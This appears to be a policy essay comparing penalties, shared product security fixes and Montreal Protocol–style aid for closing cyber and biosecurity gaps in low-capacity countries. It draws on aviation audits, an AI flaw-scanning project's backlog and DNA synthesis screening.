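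Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, after officials analysed the causes of each fault and ICAO checked the corrections (Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026)). So a lower-middle-income country can meet a demanding standard within three years. But airlines and passengers pay fees that can support an aviation regulator, whereas a ministry's network earns no such income. The world average was still only 69.8% in 2025, after more than 25 years of audits, and Aviación al Día reports that national regulators still struggle to retain qualified staff and carry out regular inspections. A high score also doesn't prove that flying has become safer, since it measures how a government supervises airlines and airports rather than how often aircraft crash.

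Internet traffic doesn't need permission to enter a country the way aircraft do. A government that blocked all traffic from a country with weak defences would cut off that country's hospitals and newspapers, while an attacker could switch to a server elsewhere. A cyber standard would need narrower penalties. For example, payment networks could delay large transfers from banks that fail an audit. Such a delay would also have given staff more time to question the forged orders from Bangladesh Bank. Controls are easier to apply in biology, because DNA-making machines and their chemical supplies are physical goods that pass through customs.

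### Repairing the product for everyone

A manufacturer that secures its product protects all its customers, whatever their governments do. It can ship the product without a shared factory password and have it install security updates automatically. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require secure settings and free security updates for most connected products from December 2027. A company that makes one version of a router for the whole world would then give buyers in Malawi the same protection, at no cost to Malawi's government. Companies could instead keep selling a cheaper, less secure model outside Europe, so the benefit to poor countries depends on whether a separate model is worth making.

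Much of the software in such products is open source, and volunteers maintain a good deal of it. AI has made its flaws easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners a powerful model to search their own code while Anthropic scanned open-source projects. By 2 November its public ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source code and only 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, considers this a serious failure.

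Anthropic's ledger undercounts repairs because it leaves out those that partners made to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that users of another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Repair has gone quickly where a company owns the code and pays engineers to maintain it, but volunteers have fallen behind. Open-source maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 flaws on the ledger that Anthropic had reported to them.

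The ledger's total also exaggerates the danger, because people have to check what the model finds. By October, Anthropic's reviewers had examined about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026)). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, judged that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not security flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

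Funding maintainers would help and would cost relatively little. In the project's first months, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If each of the 4,866 reported but unfixed flaws took one engineer two weeks, clearing the backlog would require about 200 engineers working for a year. At $200,000 each, they would cost around $41 million, less than 2% of the estimated $2.3 billion total for a cyber programme in each of 92 vulnerable states. The actual cost is probably lower, since many of the flaws are minor. Companies and the US government have started to organise such help. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) counts at least five industry initiatives announced within two months in 2026, as well as Gold Eagle, an American programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs.

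DNA synthesisers can also have built-in checks for dangerous sequences, as the new American rules for benchtop machines require, so the protection goes wherever the machine does. But someone has to keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date, and older machines without checks may reach other countries through second-hand sales.

### What a shared fix leaves undone

A software fix protects only the people who install it. The security company Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a business running the fix, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Some of that time goes on testing, because a fix can break other software. A fix may also never reach users. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), the security podcaster Josh Bressers discusses fixes that developers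 made in the main copy of a program but left out of the versions people download.

Criminals already work backwards from published patches to build attacks, and doing so is cheap. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's security team reported that its model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Pirated software, old phones that no longer receive updates and computers with poor connections are common in low-capacity countries.

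Automatic updates close most of this gap, but they spread bad updates just as quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to restart many of them by hand. If a health ministry had 300 such computers and one administrator, restarting them at half an hour each would take almost four working weeks. Attackers can exploit the same channel. In September 2025 and June 2026, malicious packages that copied themselves spread through the online libraries from which developers fetch open-source code. Tested backups and trained staff limit the damage in all these cases, but no software company supplies them to a foreign ministry as part of a product.

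### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a common standard, replacement products and aid. It set dates for ending the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Poorer countries got later deadlines and help with the cost through the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. Members could not trade the chemicals with states outside the treaty, and later stopped importing products from those states that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Joining therefore let a country keep its suppliers and customers, and gave poorer countries access to grants. All 198 eligible parties eventually joined.

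Only developed countries have to contribute to the fund. They divide the bill in proportion to their UN assessments, scaling up their shares to total 100%, with no share above 22%. If the United States paid 22% and the other contributors' UN rates totalled 50%, Germany, with a UN rate of 5.692%, would pay 5.692 × 78 ÷ 50, or about 8.9%. China counts as a developing country under the treaty and has received a great deal of money from the fund, an arrangement that rich states would hardly accept for AI.

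The fund pays the "agreed incremental cost" of compliance, meaning the extra cost a country bears because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $2 million converting its production line, and the new gas costs $100,000 a year more than the old one. If the fund covers the conversion and two years of the higher gas price, the grant is $2.2 million. The fund leaves out the factory's building and workers because the factory would have paid for them anyway. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee, and a proposal put to a vote needs a majority of each group to pass.

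Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is recovering. The fund is only part of the reason, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were affordable. Since the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the treaty has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Limits on HFC trade with countries that have not accepted the amendment begin only in 2033.

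Even this fund is short of money. It had a record $965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years (allAfrica's *Rwanda*). The treaty's expert panel had put the need at $1.2–1.7 billion, according to a record of the talks from UNEP, the UN's environment agency, so the total covers 41–58% of it. The panel expects the need to fall to $600–700 million by 2033–2035 as countries finish converting their factories (allAfrica's *Rwanda*). Network security has no such end date, so a cyber fund on this model would need money indefinitely.

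DNA screening comes closest to having an extra cost that outsiders could measure. Without a rule, many suppliers would not check their customers, and a check costs between about $1 and $14 per customer. A fund could pay for the checks, for changes to a supplier's ordering system and for an official to receive reports. It could also pay laboratories the extra price of a synthesiser with built-in screening. Trade limits would also suit DNA screening, if members of an agreement refused to buy DNA from countries outside it or to sell them synthesisers. These limits would work only if China joined, since about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are there.

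The extra cost of cyber defence depends on what the recipient would have done anyway. If a ministry replaces a $600 computer that no longer receives updates, the extra cost is the full $600 if it would otherwise have kept the machine for years, and nothing if it was about to buy a new one. Only the ministry knows what it would have done, and it can get more money by saying it would have kept the old machine. Donors could instead agree on fixed grants for a short list of measures, such as $300 towards each replaced computer or the full price of a second login check. Some ministries would receive more than they needed, but donors would not have to guess what each had planned. The extra cost of clearing hijacked machines is easier to work out, because it is almost the whole cost.

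### Cost, speed and fairness

| | Who bears the cost | How long it takes | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Mostly the listed country | A year's warning, then two years or more on the list | States that want to comply but lack money or staff |
| Shared fixes | Makers, volunteer maintainers and their sponsors | Roughly three to five months for a software repair | People with old, pirated or offline systems |
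| Aid | Donors | The Pandemic Fund paid out 27% of approved project money in nearly two years | Countries that donors overlook |

Shared fixes are the best value where they work, because one repair serves every country and does not need a government's consent. They also suit the risk from misaligned AI better than penalties do, because that risk has a deadline and penalties based on a list published three times a year work slowly. Penalties can only push governments to act, and a government with five security specialists can do little more under threat than it did before.

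Safer products make aid cheaper. If a ministry has 1,000 computers and an administrator spends half an hour a month updating each by hand, the work takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. If updates are automatic and only the 5% that fail need to be done by hand, it takes 25 hours. A donor could then pay for backups and emergency staff instead of routine maintenance. Donors can also use a standard to judge what a country still lacks and when they can stop paying for equipment.

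Penalties are defensible mainly against governments that could comply and choose not to. Varian's analysis of a standard of due care supports this, because the rule raised the weaker party's effort but left it worse off unless somebody compensated it. The Montreal Protocol compensated poorer states and gave them more time to comply. A treaty on DNA screening could likewise pay for software and officials at the start and limit trade only with countries that refuse this help. For network security, governments could begin with product rules in the large markets and grants for installation and recovery, and reserve penalties for states that shelter criminals.
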